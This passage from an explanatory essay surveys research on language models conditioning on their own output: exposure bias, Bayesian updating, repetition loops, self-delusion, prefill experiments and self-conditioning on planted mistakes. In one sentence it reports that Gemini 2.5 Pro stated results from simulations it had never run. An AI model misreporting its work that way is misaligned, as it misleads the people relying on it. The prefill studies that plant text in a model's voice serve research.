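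The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, but people continue the same sentence in many ways. For experts who act partly at random, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed for a given total error can still grow with the square of the length. The result also assumes that the network could in principle reproduce the expert exactly, which no network trained on the whole internet is likely to do. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that without this assumption, the gap between the model's texts and the real ones can grow with length, even if the same network with different weights would have kept it small. Every training objective that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness. Methods without it exist in theory but need impractical amounts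 of computation.

These theorems limit how far a text may stray but not in which direction, so exposure bias doesn't favour any particular character by itself. The network could still favour one by inferring what kind of author writes such odd text. For example, a page with several slips looks like the work of a careless author, so careless characters may become more probable. Measurements of the self-conditioning effect, in which a model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes, test this possibility. The general way to detect exposure bias is to compare the model's next predictions after its own text with those after human text of the same length and subject.

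### Updates that give evidence the wrong weight

A network can also read its context correctly but update on it too strongly or too weakly. Suppose that in the A/B example the network counts every token twice. An A then lowers Waluigi's weight to 1/5 instead of 1/3, while a B still raises it to 1. At a sampling temperature of 1, his expected weight after one token is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4, the same drop that a temperature of 0.5 caused. If the network instead counts each token as half, his expected weight rises to 0.56, because an A counts too little in Luigi's favour while a single B still rules Luigi out.

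Real models can respond too weakly or too strongly to evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 100 flips of a biased coin. The models saw one flip per turn, and the study recorded their probability of heads for the next flip. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the correct answer after n heads in t flips is (n + 1)/(t + 2), which is about 75% after 75 heads in 100 flips. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

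The experimenters supplied those flips, so the result shows only how the models update on flips they are given. But suppose a model sees 75 heads in 100 flips, forecasts a 90% chance of heads, and then continues the list itself. It will write heads nine times in ten, which raises the share of heads in the context and can raise the next forecast further, until nearly every new flip is heads. This overreaction favours whichever character is ahead, while the smaller models' underreaction would pull the list back towards an even mix.

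Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) assessed such models more favourably in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. In their coin experiments, the models broadly followed Bayes' rule, and most of the deviation came from skewed starting beliefs. A skewed starting belief is a matter of selection and would affect the first token as much as the hundredth. The feedback itself can favour one character only if the model reads what it wrote.

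In their 2024 coin-flip tests, Falck and colleagues gave each model 50 flips and let it write either 25 or 100 more. Most models passed the martingale test on the short continuations, but GPT-4 failed it for two of the three coins. The largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training that GPT-3 had not had, may explain the difference. They also point out that rare lapses add up over a long text. A 1% chance per step of departing from proper updating becomes a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps.

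The drift that Kim and colleagues measured in repeated answers to one question lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B got 78% of a set of commonsense questions right when asked once, but 50% when the researchers took its answer from the list it had written while reading its own earlier answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they put five independently drawn answers at the top of the list. Fine-tuning the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones removed most of the drift.

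The clearest evidence of a direction comes from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*. They had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A second model read the reasoning and scored how strongly each step favoured the proposition, from 0 to 1. He and colleagues then fitted a line:

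change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀

Under ideal updating, the earlier belief does not predict the change, so β₁ is zero. A positive β₁ means beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, relative to the other questions in the set. With a β₁ of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% gains five percentage points more per step than one that starts at 30%.

The slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, averaging about 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for the Reddit opinions. Random scoring errors can't explain this, because when the scorer rates an earlier belief too high by chance, the belief will tend to appear to fall afterwards, which pushes the slope below zero. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides of the forecasting questions, the effect went away, with 12 of the 18 slopes negative and none significantly different from zero. On the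 Reddit opinions and the paper decisions, however, 35 of the 36 slopes were still positive under debate, so an opponent doesn't reliably stop a stance from growing stronger. If characters behave like opinions, the feedback would favour whichever character the opening lines suggest.

Newer models update probabilities much more accurately when they can work through the calculation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models invented proteins to classify, along with the starting probabilities and the exact chance of each experimental result. Without reasoning steps, every model they tested ended up giving the true class a probability that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian agent's. With reasoning steps, recent open models such as Gemma 4 came close to the exact posterior. On a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5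 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but matched the ideal agent once it could execute code.

This ability may help little when a model writes characters. The models in that experiment were given a list of hypotheses and told to work out their probabilities. A model writing dialogue isn't asked to calculate the probability that Ben is grudging, and it produces each word from a single forecast of the kind that did poorly without reasoning.

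The length of an interaction also matters. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) introduced the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which compares a model's updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied it to models playing games over many rounds. The models' updates were approximately Bayesian early on, but became smaller and less Bayesian as play continued. If the same holds for a model's beliefs about who is speaking, an early impression would be hard to correct, because later evidence would move the model less than it should.

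### Phrases that make themselves more likely

Once a phrase has appeared in a text, a language model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. This is partly good prediction. Songs have choruses and forms repeat their headings, so a second copy of a line is evidence that the document is repetitive. As with Ben's sour replies, an ideal predictor would raise the probability of repetition after a repeat and lower it after anything else, and these changes would cancel out on average. The probability drifts on average when the network overestimates how much repetition should follow from repetition, or when the sampling code makes likely tokens even more likely.

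*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports an early measurement. The researchers pasted the same sentence into the context repeatedly and recorded the probability of its tokens at each copy. The probability rose with almost every copy. They pasted the copies in by hand because models don't always fall into loops, and real loops often contain stray tokens or small changes that make them hard to measure. In a loop that the model wrote itself, the probability of the word "located" rose in the same way.

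*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) extended this to larger models. Ten copies of a sentence markedly raised its probability in every model tested, and even a single repeated token could start the process. The earlier study had found a weaker effect for sentences of random tokens, and the later paper suggests that model size may explain the difference.

The sampling method affects whether a rising probability turns into a loop. Suppose a repeat has reached 60%, and ten other continuations share the remaining 40% evenly. At a temperature of 1, the model picks one of the others four times in ten. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which shrinks the ten small ones far more than the large one and raises the repeat to 96%. If the code always takes the most likely token, a method called *greedy decoding*, the repetition continues unless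 the repeat's probability falls below that of another continuation. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes loops as especially persistent under greedy decoding. It also describes earlier work on neurons whose activity rises with each cycle, and on repetitive training documents as a possible source of the looping. Changes to training that weaken the rise in probability have reduced looping.

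It is harder to say how readily the newest models loop. The repeated answers that Kim and colleagues collected in 2026 levelled off on average instead of converging on one letter. But an average can hide loops, because it would look like a steady, undecided mixture even if half the lists consisted only of As and the other half only of Bs.

Repetition can strengthen a character even when the wording varies. Sydney's declarations of love differed in wording but kept returning to one theme, so the context filled with near-copies of the same few sentences. A character whose conversation wanders leaves fewer near-copies, so repetition would favour obsessive characters over flexible ones, whatever their morals. Evidence of this effect would be a phrase or theme whose probability rises more with each copy than it would in human documents with the same number of copies.

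### Post-training that narrows the forecast

Post-training changes the forecasts themselves. In a common form of it, developers reward some texts over others and penalise the network for moving too far from its earlier forecasts. If r is the reward for a text and β sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Suppose a polite reply started at 90% and a rude one at 10%, and the polite reply earns 2β more reward. The extra reward multiplies the odds of nine to one by e², or about 7.4, which raises the polite reply to 98.5%. Researchers measure this narrowing by *entropy*, which is high when a forecast spreads over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Entropy falls from 1.3 bits for a forecast of 60, 30 and 10% to 0.16 bits for one of 98, 1 and 1%.

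*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports that entropy drops sharply when a post-trained model writes as the Assistant, and that this drop distinguishes text the model produces itself from other text. The coin-flip test by Marks and colleagues fits this pattern: the post-trained model strongly favoured one outcome, while the base model typically did not.

Narrowing by itself is selection. If the code samples at a temperature of 1, the Assistant has a large share of the probability before the first word, and the feedback needn't add to it. In practice, narrowing and feedback can reinforce each other, because narrowed text may be easier to recognise. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model in that paper, gave a probability of 85 to 88% to having written its own one-sentence summaries, but only 5% when it had written the summary while playing a pirate. If the network uses the same cues while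 writing, each line in the Assistant's style is strong evidence that the next line should be in that style too. The cues aren't specific to post-trained text, though, since the model was about as confident that it had written a base model's summaries.

Training narrows the model's forecast towards whatever character the developers rewarded. Usually that is the Assistant they wanted, so the narrowing works against takeover by a villain. If training also gave the Assistant an unwanted trait, such as a habit of flattery, the narrowing would preserve that trait too. Narrowing from training should appear in the first token after the prompt and persist at a temperature of 1. The feedback is contributing if the forecast instead starts out broad and narrows faster as the model reads its own lines than as it reads comparable lines by someone else.

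Several of these departures can act on one text, so an experimenter has to change one condition at a time to tell them apart.

| Departure from ideal sampling | What it favours | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature, or discarding unlikely tokens | Characters whose lines are the likeliest tokens, including those with stock phrases | The advantage disappears at a temperature of 1 with all tokens kept |
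| Exposure bias | No fixed character, though careless ones may gain after slips | Predictions get worse after the model's own text than after similar human text |
| Overreaction to the context | Usually the character that is already ahead | Forecasts are more extreme than the evidence supports, and beliefs move further the way they lean |
| Underreaction to the context | Characters whom good evidence should have ruled out | Forecasts stay too close to where they started |
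| Repetition | Characters with fixed phrases or themes | Each copy raises a phrase's probability by more than it would in human documents |
| Narrowing by post-training | The character that developers rewarded, usually the Assistant | Entropy is low from the first token, even at a temperature of 1, but not in the base model |

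## When a model takes its own words as evidence about the world

Even a perfect predictor, sampled at a temperature of 1, can draw false conclusions from its own output. Suppose a customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu. The chatbot can't see the menu, so the code draws a plausible reply, such as "We have cheeseburgers." People who wrote such sentences in the training data had usually read the menu, so their sentences were good evidence about the food. The chatbot's reply came from a random draw, but it enters the context in the same form, so the model's later predictions assume that cheeseburgers are on the menu. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with a similar imagined dialogue, in which the customer keeps insisting on tacos and the chatbot keeps returning to cheeseburgers. The paper calls this error *self-delusion*.

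### The prize and the frog

Their minimal example has two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box that someone opens, and o is what is inside the opened box. The model does well when it only watches an expert. Before the expert opens a box, the model gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, and it is always right.

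When the model chooses, it gives each of the expert's possible moves a probability of 50%, so the code draws a box at random, say box 1, and adds the choice to the context. The model then makes the same inference as before and assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if the code had drawn that one. Half the time, the chosen box contains a frog instead of the prize.

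*Conditioning* on the choice treats it as something the model observed. *Intervening*, written do(a), treats it as something the model did. The two posteriors are as follows, where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one:

Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ, is what makes the expert's choice informative. It drops out for the model's own choice because the model chose without knowing θ, so its choice carries no information about the prize.

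| After the model opens box 1 | Prize in box 1 | Prize in box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that the expert would have opened box 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior before looking inside, conditioning | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior before looking inside, intervening | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Posterior after finding a frog, conditioning | undefined | undefined |
| Posterior after finding a frog, intervening | 0 | 1 |

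The conditioning model gave the frog a probability of zero, so conditioning on a frog would mean dividing zero by zero. The martingale property doesn't prevent any of this. Averaged over the two possible draws, the model's belief in box 1 is still 50%. But in any single run it is either 0% or 100%, and the draw that moved it there had nothing to do with the prize.

The problem remains when experts are right only most of the time. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model treats its own pull as evidence of which arm is best, the odds that it pulled the best arm rather than any particular other arm rise sixfold. If the pull then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of three, so an unrewarded pull still doubles the odds that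 the arm is best. Two of the three printed runs settled on a bad arm, one of them pulling it 19 times out of 20. When the model treated its past pulls as interventions rather than evidence, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm.

### What the correction requires

The corrected procedure is *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. The model's forecast for the expert's action is a weighted mixture over the possible values of θ, so drawing an action from it is the same as drawing a hypothesis from the model's current beliefs and then doing what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. The model updates only on the result and draws a new hypothesis for the next round. In the box example, the model acts for one move as if the prize were in box 1, then drops that assumption. If it also conditioned on its action, it would keep the assumption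 as if it had observed evidence for it.

Intervening also requires knowing what causes what. In the original game, the prize's location influences the expert's choice, and do(a) removes that influence. Suppose instead that a host waits for the player to choose and then puts the prize in the chosen box. Choosing box 1 now determines where the prize is, so do(a) correctly gives certainty. Recordings of either game would always show the prize in the opened box, so no number of them would be enough to distinguish the two games.

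A network receives only tokens, but training can teach it which of them are evidence. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the network predicts the expert's next action, and the code samples an action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the network according to how little probability it gave to that action. This signal is *counterfactual* because the expert's action never takes place, while the signal for observations, such as what is in the box, is *factual* because training uses what happened. The network's own choices are unrelated to the prize, so half of them reveal a frog, and the network learns not to infer anything about the prize from them.

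The procedure resembles DAgger, in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations the learner reaches. But DAgger addresses unfamiliar situations. A learner that could already predict the expert perfectly would gain little from it, but would still be subject to self-delusion.

Recordings alone don't allow this kind of training. If the network opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in box 2 in that game. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings, which includes pre-training on human text. Language adds another difficulty, because either party might write any given word. The network would have to learn each token in two versions, one observed and one intervened. For three tokens with two possible values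 each, that makes 64 possible histories instead of eight.

### The padlock experiment

Real outcomes can take the place of the expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on a game with a padlock that has 15 two-position switches. The switches start in random positions, the player flips one per turn, and the lock opens when all 15 match a secret code. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips. The network could learn the first ten digits, which were the same in every game, but had no way of knowing the last five, which changed from game to game.

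A smaller version, with three fixed and three changing digits, shows how the delusion arises. Suppose the network flips the last three switches one at a time, going from 000 to 100 to 110 to 111. An expert would flip all three only if the code ended in 111, so the network predicts with nearly 100% confidence that the lock will now open. But it has tried only four of the eight possible endings, so a random code would be among them only half the time.

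The delusion measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's forecast that the lock will open and the true probabilities, and it is zero when they agree. For the 15-switch lock, it was 1.3863 after training on the experts. A network that was certain of success when the true chance was 25% would score about the same. The researchers then had the network play, labelled each game according to whether the lock had really opened, and trained the network further on these games. The measure fell to 0.1773, about the score for a forecast of 53% when the true chance is 25%.

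The network's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the others at most once tries no more than six of the 32 possible endings, so it can succeed at most 18.75% of the time. Both results are below this limit, so the extra training seems to have corrected the network's confidence without teaching it to keep searching. The expert games were still useful, since a network trained only on random play opened the lock in only 0.05% of games.

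The extra training worked because the network's flips in its own games were unrelated to the hidden digits, so the new data lacked the misleading link. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining removes the delusion in a simple one-step game if the hidden fact is random each time and the data include the real result. Training on the network's output without real results would teach it the delusion as fact.

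### Facts outside the text and facts the text creates

A restaurant's menu exists before the conversation starts, so the chatbot's sentence doesn't change it, and anyone who looks at the menu can see that the sentence is false. The temper of Ben, the character asked to help with the sofa, exists only in the script. If the model writes "I suppose so", nobody can check whether Ben was really willing, because the line is part of what makes him grudging. This is like the game in which the host places the prize after the player chooses. Raising the weight of the grudging Ben from 20% to 67% is therefore ordinary coherent sampling.

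Treating Ben's lines as interventions would spoil the scene, because the weight on a grudging Ben would stay at 20% whatever he had said. After a sour remark, the next reply would still come from a willing Ben 80% of the time.

When Ortega and colleagues apply their argument to language models, θ stands for anything the human writers knew that the model can't see, including their intentions and emotional state. The argument holds for a user's mood, because the user is a real person and the chatbot's words aren't evidence about how they feel. It doesn't hold for the mood of a character the model is making up, so in that case the factor P(a | θ) should stay in.

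A model can also make the opposite error and treat something its own output will settle as already fixed. In another game from Douglas and colleagues, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who pick at random, and the code then has it generate moves typical of winning games. Only a third of winning games begin with a diamond, because most random players who start with one later pick a heart and lose. The model therefore starts with a heart two times in three, predicting its later moves as if a random player would make them, even though it would have followed a diamond with two more and won.

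Chatbots treat their own answers as evidence about outside facts. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B twice to choose between two latitudes for a city. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx", and in some conditions it also included advice attributed to another model. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by 21 percentage points, though the answer contained no new information about the city.

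Copying doesn't explain this. When researchers planted a wrong answer as the model's own to the simple question of which of two numbers was even, the model switched away from it 74.5% of the time. The effect also disappeared when they told the model that the visible latitude answer came from a different model. The evidence warrants nearly the reverse, because another model's answer could be new information, while the model's own answer isn't.

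In longer answers, a model's confidence can recover soon after it makes something up. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of up to eight billion parameters with a larger model from the same family. At the start of an unsupported claim, a model's uncertainty about the next token jumped, then halved within one token. Its disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve. Part of the quick recovery may occur because the rest of a name is easy to predict after its first syllable. But a claim that followed an unsupported one was also 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported as a claim that followed a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size.

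### An assistant's character is a mixed case

Post-training sets a chatbot's weights before a conversation begins, so no reply can change its general tendencies. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of answering a certain question rudely, and the code draws a rude answer. The chance in a new conversation is still 10%, so the draw doesn't show that the chatbot has become ruder. But the speaker in this conversation has been rude, and a coherent continuation should reflect that. It is therefore right to condition on the reply when predicting the rest of this conversation, but not when estimating the chatbot's general tendencies.

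We can test how much a character depends on the text and how much on training by planting words in the assistant's voice. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about everyday preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven paraphrases. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option and let the model continue. If the character came only from the text, the model would adopt the planted view, and if it came only from training, the model would always return to its usual one. When the planted text was in its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted view 48.6% of the time, counting answers that only hedged. So both matter, at least for low-stakes preferences.

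In about half of the cases where Opus 4.5 moved away from planted reasoning, it still attributed the text to itself when asked, so it didn't need to notice the tampering to resist it. When the planted text was the opening of its visible answer, it more often identified the text as foreign but went along with it anyway. In every model tested, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the planted text contradicted the model's usual preference as when it agreed. The trained preference acts like a strong prior that a few contrary lines only sometimes overcome. However, planted arguments differ from lines the model would have sampled itself, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a character drifts without planted text.

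The trained character also remains a point of comparison when the model plays someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played roles such as a pirate or a dragon and judged, in each role, whether it had written various texts. For these distinctive roles, the verdict depended on how much less uncertain the model was when reading the text in the role than when reading it as the Assistant. Comparing the role with a persona other than the Assistant usually predicted the verdicts less well.

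A chatbot settles some content before it writes its first word, unlike in the game of twenty questions, where no object was fixed at the start. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that a post-trained model often commits to a topic in advance. Given prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting" 50 times each, it concentrated its answers on fewer topics than the base model did in all eight subject areas. When the researchers started its answer with a different topic, its uncertainty stayed higher through the rest of the reply. The opening words therefore partly reveal a choice the network has already made. If the network can still read that choice from its internal state, there is no delusion, because conditioning and intervening give the same forecast when the chooser knows θ.

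### Models that recognise their own text

A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can distinguish them from other text. The Scientist AI design has its Predictor, the component that estimates probabilities, treat its answers as interventions. An ordinary chatbot would have to learn in training to tell its own words from other text. Chat formatting marks which turn belongs to the assistant, but it doesn't show whether the model generated the text in that turn or someone inserted it.

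Post-trained models respond differently to their own text. G. and Lindsey had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The base version of Llama did not show this effect. The effect was essentially absent in models with about two billion parameters and reached about 0.14 to 0.58 bits per token in those with about 70 billion. In OLMo-3 32B, it first appeared after fine-tuning on example replies, but only in the assistant's turn. Later stages of post-training extended it to text outside that turn.

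Part of the mechanism is an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. When the researchers lowered this signal, the model became less uncertain about the next token, and raising it had the opposite effect. Few tokens in a model's own text are surprising to it, so reading that text tends to make it more confident.

This reaction doesn't eliminate self-delusion. If a model treated its own words as interventions, describing the menu wouldn't make it more certain about the menu. But these models become more certain of what comes next, and Gemma became more certain that its answer was correct. The two effects may have different causes, since being certain of the next word isn't the same as being certain of a fact.

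Models can also report that someone has inserted text, but through a different mechanism. G. and Lindsey replaced Llama's stored representation of an open-ended question with one from a question about a specific topic. The model then reported that its own freely written answer was planted, because the answer no longer matched the stored intention. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model compares the two only when it has to give a verdict. The part of the change along the surprise and uncertainty signals had no effect on the verdict.

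This explicit recognition is unreliable. In the preference tests by Wang and colleagues, Opus 4.5 never denied writing its own text, but it recognized only 9 to 35% of the planted text that opposed its preferences. With the most helpful prompting, it recognized 95% of planted reasoning. Some of the cues it and other models used had little to do with authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded, and hidden formatting tags left by the testing software also affected models' judgments. When the researchers replaced an assistant turn and simply asked models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned the change, and only rarely.

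## Experiments in which a model's past mistakes cause new ones

Because chatbots rarely notice planted text, an experimenter can rewrite a model's earlier replies and measure how the next reply changes. Mistakes such as wrong sums are convenient to plant because they're easier to score than a trait like sourness, which people may disagree about. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used this method to measure the *self-conditioning effect*, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

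### Keeping a running sum

The prompt in their experiment contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to reply with the total so far. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The prompt supplies all the knowledge and the whole plan, so the model only has to look up numbers and add them. When the researchers tested these two steps separately, the models did both almost perfectly.

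The experiment tested seven open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion, which were told to answer immediately without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

One wrong total would make every later total wrong too, even if the model made no new mistakes. Sinha and colleagues therefore also scored each turn by itself. For example, if the model replies 90 instead of 88 and must then add −31, 59 counts as correct because it is 31 less than 90. This *turn accuracy* also fell as the runs went on.

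### What a constant error rate would predict

Suppose that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing H steps without a mistake is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model can complete at that rate:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

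With p at 99% and s at 50%, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising p to 99.9% increases H to 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task ten times longer. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, where he declared on a slide that autoregressive language models are doomed. Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they appear to.

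The error rate can depart from this formula in two ways. It might rise with the length of the text. If it starts at 1% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per step, half of all runs contain a mistake by step 29 instead of step 69. Or it might rise only after a mistake. If it is 1% until the first mistake and 10% afterwards, the timing of the first mistake doesn't change, so half of all runs still reach step 69 without one. But the expected number of mistakes in 100 steps rises from 1 to 4.3, and turn accuracy at step 100 falls from 99% to 93.3%.

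Self-conditioning is the second kind of departure. It can lower turn accuracy only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why Qwen3-32B fails early. One possible explanation is that the first turn is unusually easy, since the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number.

### Histories with a chosen share of mistakes

Even turn accuracy can fall without past mistakes causing new ones, because the context gets longer with every turn and models often use long contexts less well. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The histories all have the same number of turns, so differences in accuracy between them can't be due to length. When every artificial reply is correct, any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn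 100 must have a cause other than past mistakes.

Both causes mattered. Even when the history contained no mistakes, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, though larger models did better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no mistakes. But accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of planted mistakes rose, even in these three. Larger models therefore lose much less accuracy over a long text, but are no less affected by the mistakes in it.

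Gemma 3 12B also sustained the task for longer when the researchers gave it only its most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. The model can do without older turns because the latest total contains everything it needs from them. On its own, this result is weaker evidence than the edited histories, because a smaller window shortens the history as well as removing mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed runs by AI agents, looking for cases in which the agent kept repeating or building on an earlier mistake. They estimate that such cases made up about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48% on ALFWorld, a test of household tasks in a text-based world. They judged existing records and did not alter the agents' histories, so the estimates don't show that a clean history would have prevented these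 failures.

### Reasoning before answering

The Qwen3 models trained to reason were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of planted mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For these models, the results support the claim in a later heading of the paper that reasoning before answering "fixes" self-conditioning, not just the abstract's weaker claim that it "mitigates" it. But the models all came from one family and did one simple task.

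Asking the non-reasoning Gemma 3 models to think step by step didn't stop them from making more mistakes after a faulty history, even when the researchers added matching written steps to every earlier turn. Telling models to check their previous total first helped Gemma 3 in the early turns, but the checks soon filled its context window. The instruction barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

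Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to get the answer right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. The chat software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may weaken the influence of those turns. The researchers read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. Presumably the models were adding up the numbers again from the start, in which case an old mistake couldn't affect the new total.

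Reasoning helps less if the model has to engage with the mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two failed attempts at it, and told them to verify each attempt and then write a new solution. The attempts were real outputs of strong open models, and the problems came from eight tests of mathematics, science, code and puzzles. The researchers kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 13 such problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each.

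| Model | No attempt shown | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Scores typically dropped by 10 to 20% across the tests, but the strongest closed models lost less, and sometimes nothing. On problems from the 2024 HMMT competition, GPT-5 scored 76.6% without a failed attempt and 77.7% with one.

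Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to find out what the models carried over from the failed attempts. In this game, a player combines four whole numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers as leaves and the operations as branching points. The *tree edit distance* between two solutions counts the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. By this measure, new solutions were closer to the failed attempt when the model had been shown it than when it hadn't. The models were therefore reusing the structure of the failed attempt, even though they had been told to look for its mistakes.

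Even when the models were told that the attempt was wrong, their accuracy dropped on every test except a general-knowledge one, and their Game of 24 solutions still resembled the failed attempt. Cheng and colleagues then looked only at cases where the model had correctly identified the attempt as wrong. The Nemotron models did about as well in these cases as they did with no attempt, or better, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Selecting these cases favours the models, because a model that identifies a mistake is more likely to be able to solve the problem.

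The same thing can happen when a model revises its own work. When the researchers repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its previous solution to improve, its accuracy fell with each round. Accuracy rose steadily when they instead took a majority vote over solutions the model had written without seeing the others. Rewriting or filtering the failed attempts helped, as did training a model to start afresh once it had judged an attempt wrong, but neither approach fully restored accuracy.

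So reasoning protects a model from an old mistake when the model can work out the answer without the old text, as in the running sum. When the model has to read and assess a worked solution, it can imitate the method as well as the answer, and it may still follow the method after recognising that the answer is wrong.

### Taking the past replies out

The Sydney transcript couldn't show whether Roose's questions or the chatbot's own answers kept the character going. Several groups have now tested the effect of a model's own replies in ordinary tasks by removing them and keeping the user's messages. Most use a benchmark by Philippe Laban and colleagues, in which a simulated user reveals the details of a task over several turns. Models do much worse on it than when they get the same details in one message, partly because they guess an answer too early and then stick to it.

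Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (*MAIGO*, 2026) took finished conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, deleted all the model's earlier replies, and had it write the final answer again.

| Task | Correct with past replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools | 16.8% | 54.5% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 60.2% | 78.0% |
| Database queries | 38.2% | 43.2% |
| Writing Python functions | 74.4% | 79.9% |

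The first three gains are statistically significant, but the gain for Python functions is not. The user's messages were identical in both conditions, so the model's own replies must have caused the difference, though deleting them also made the context shorter.

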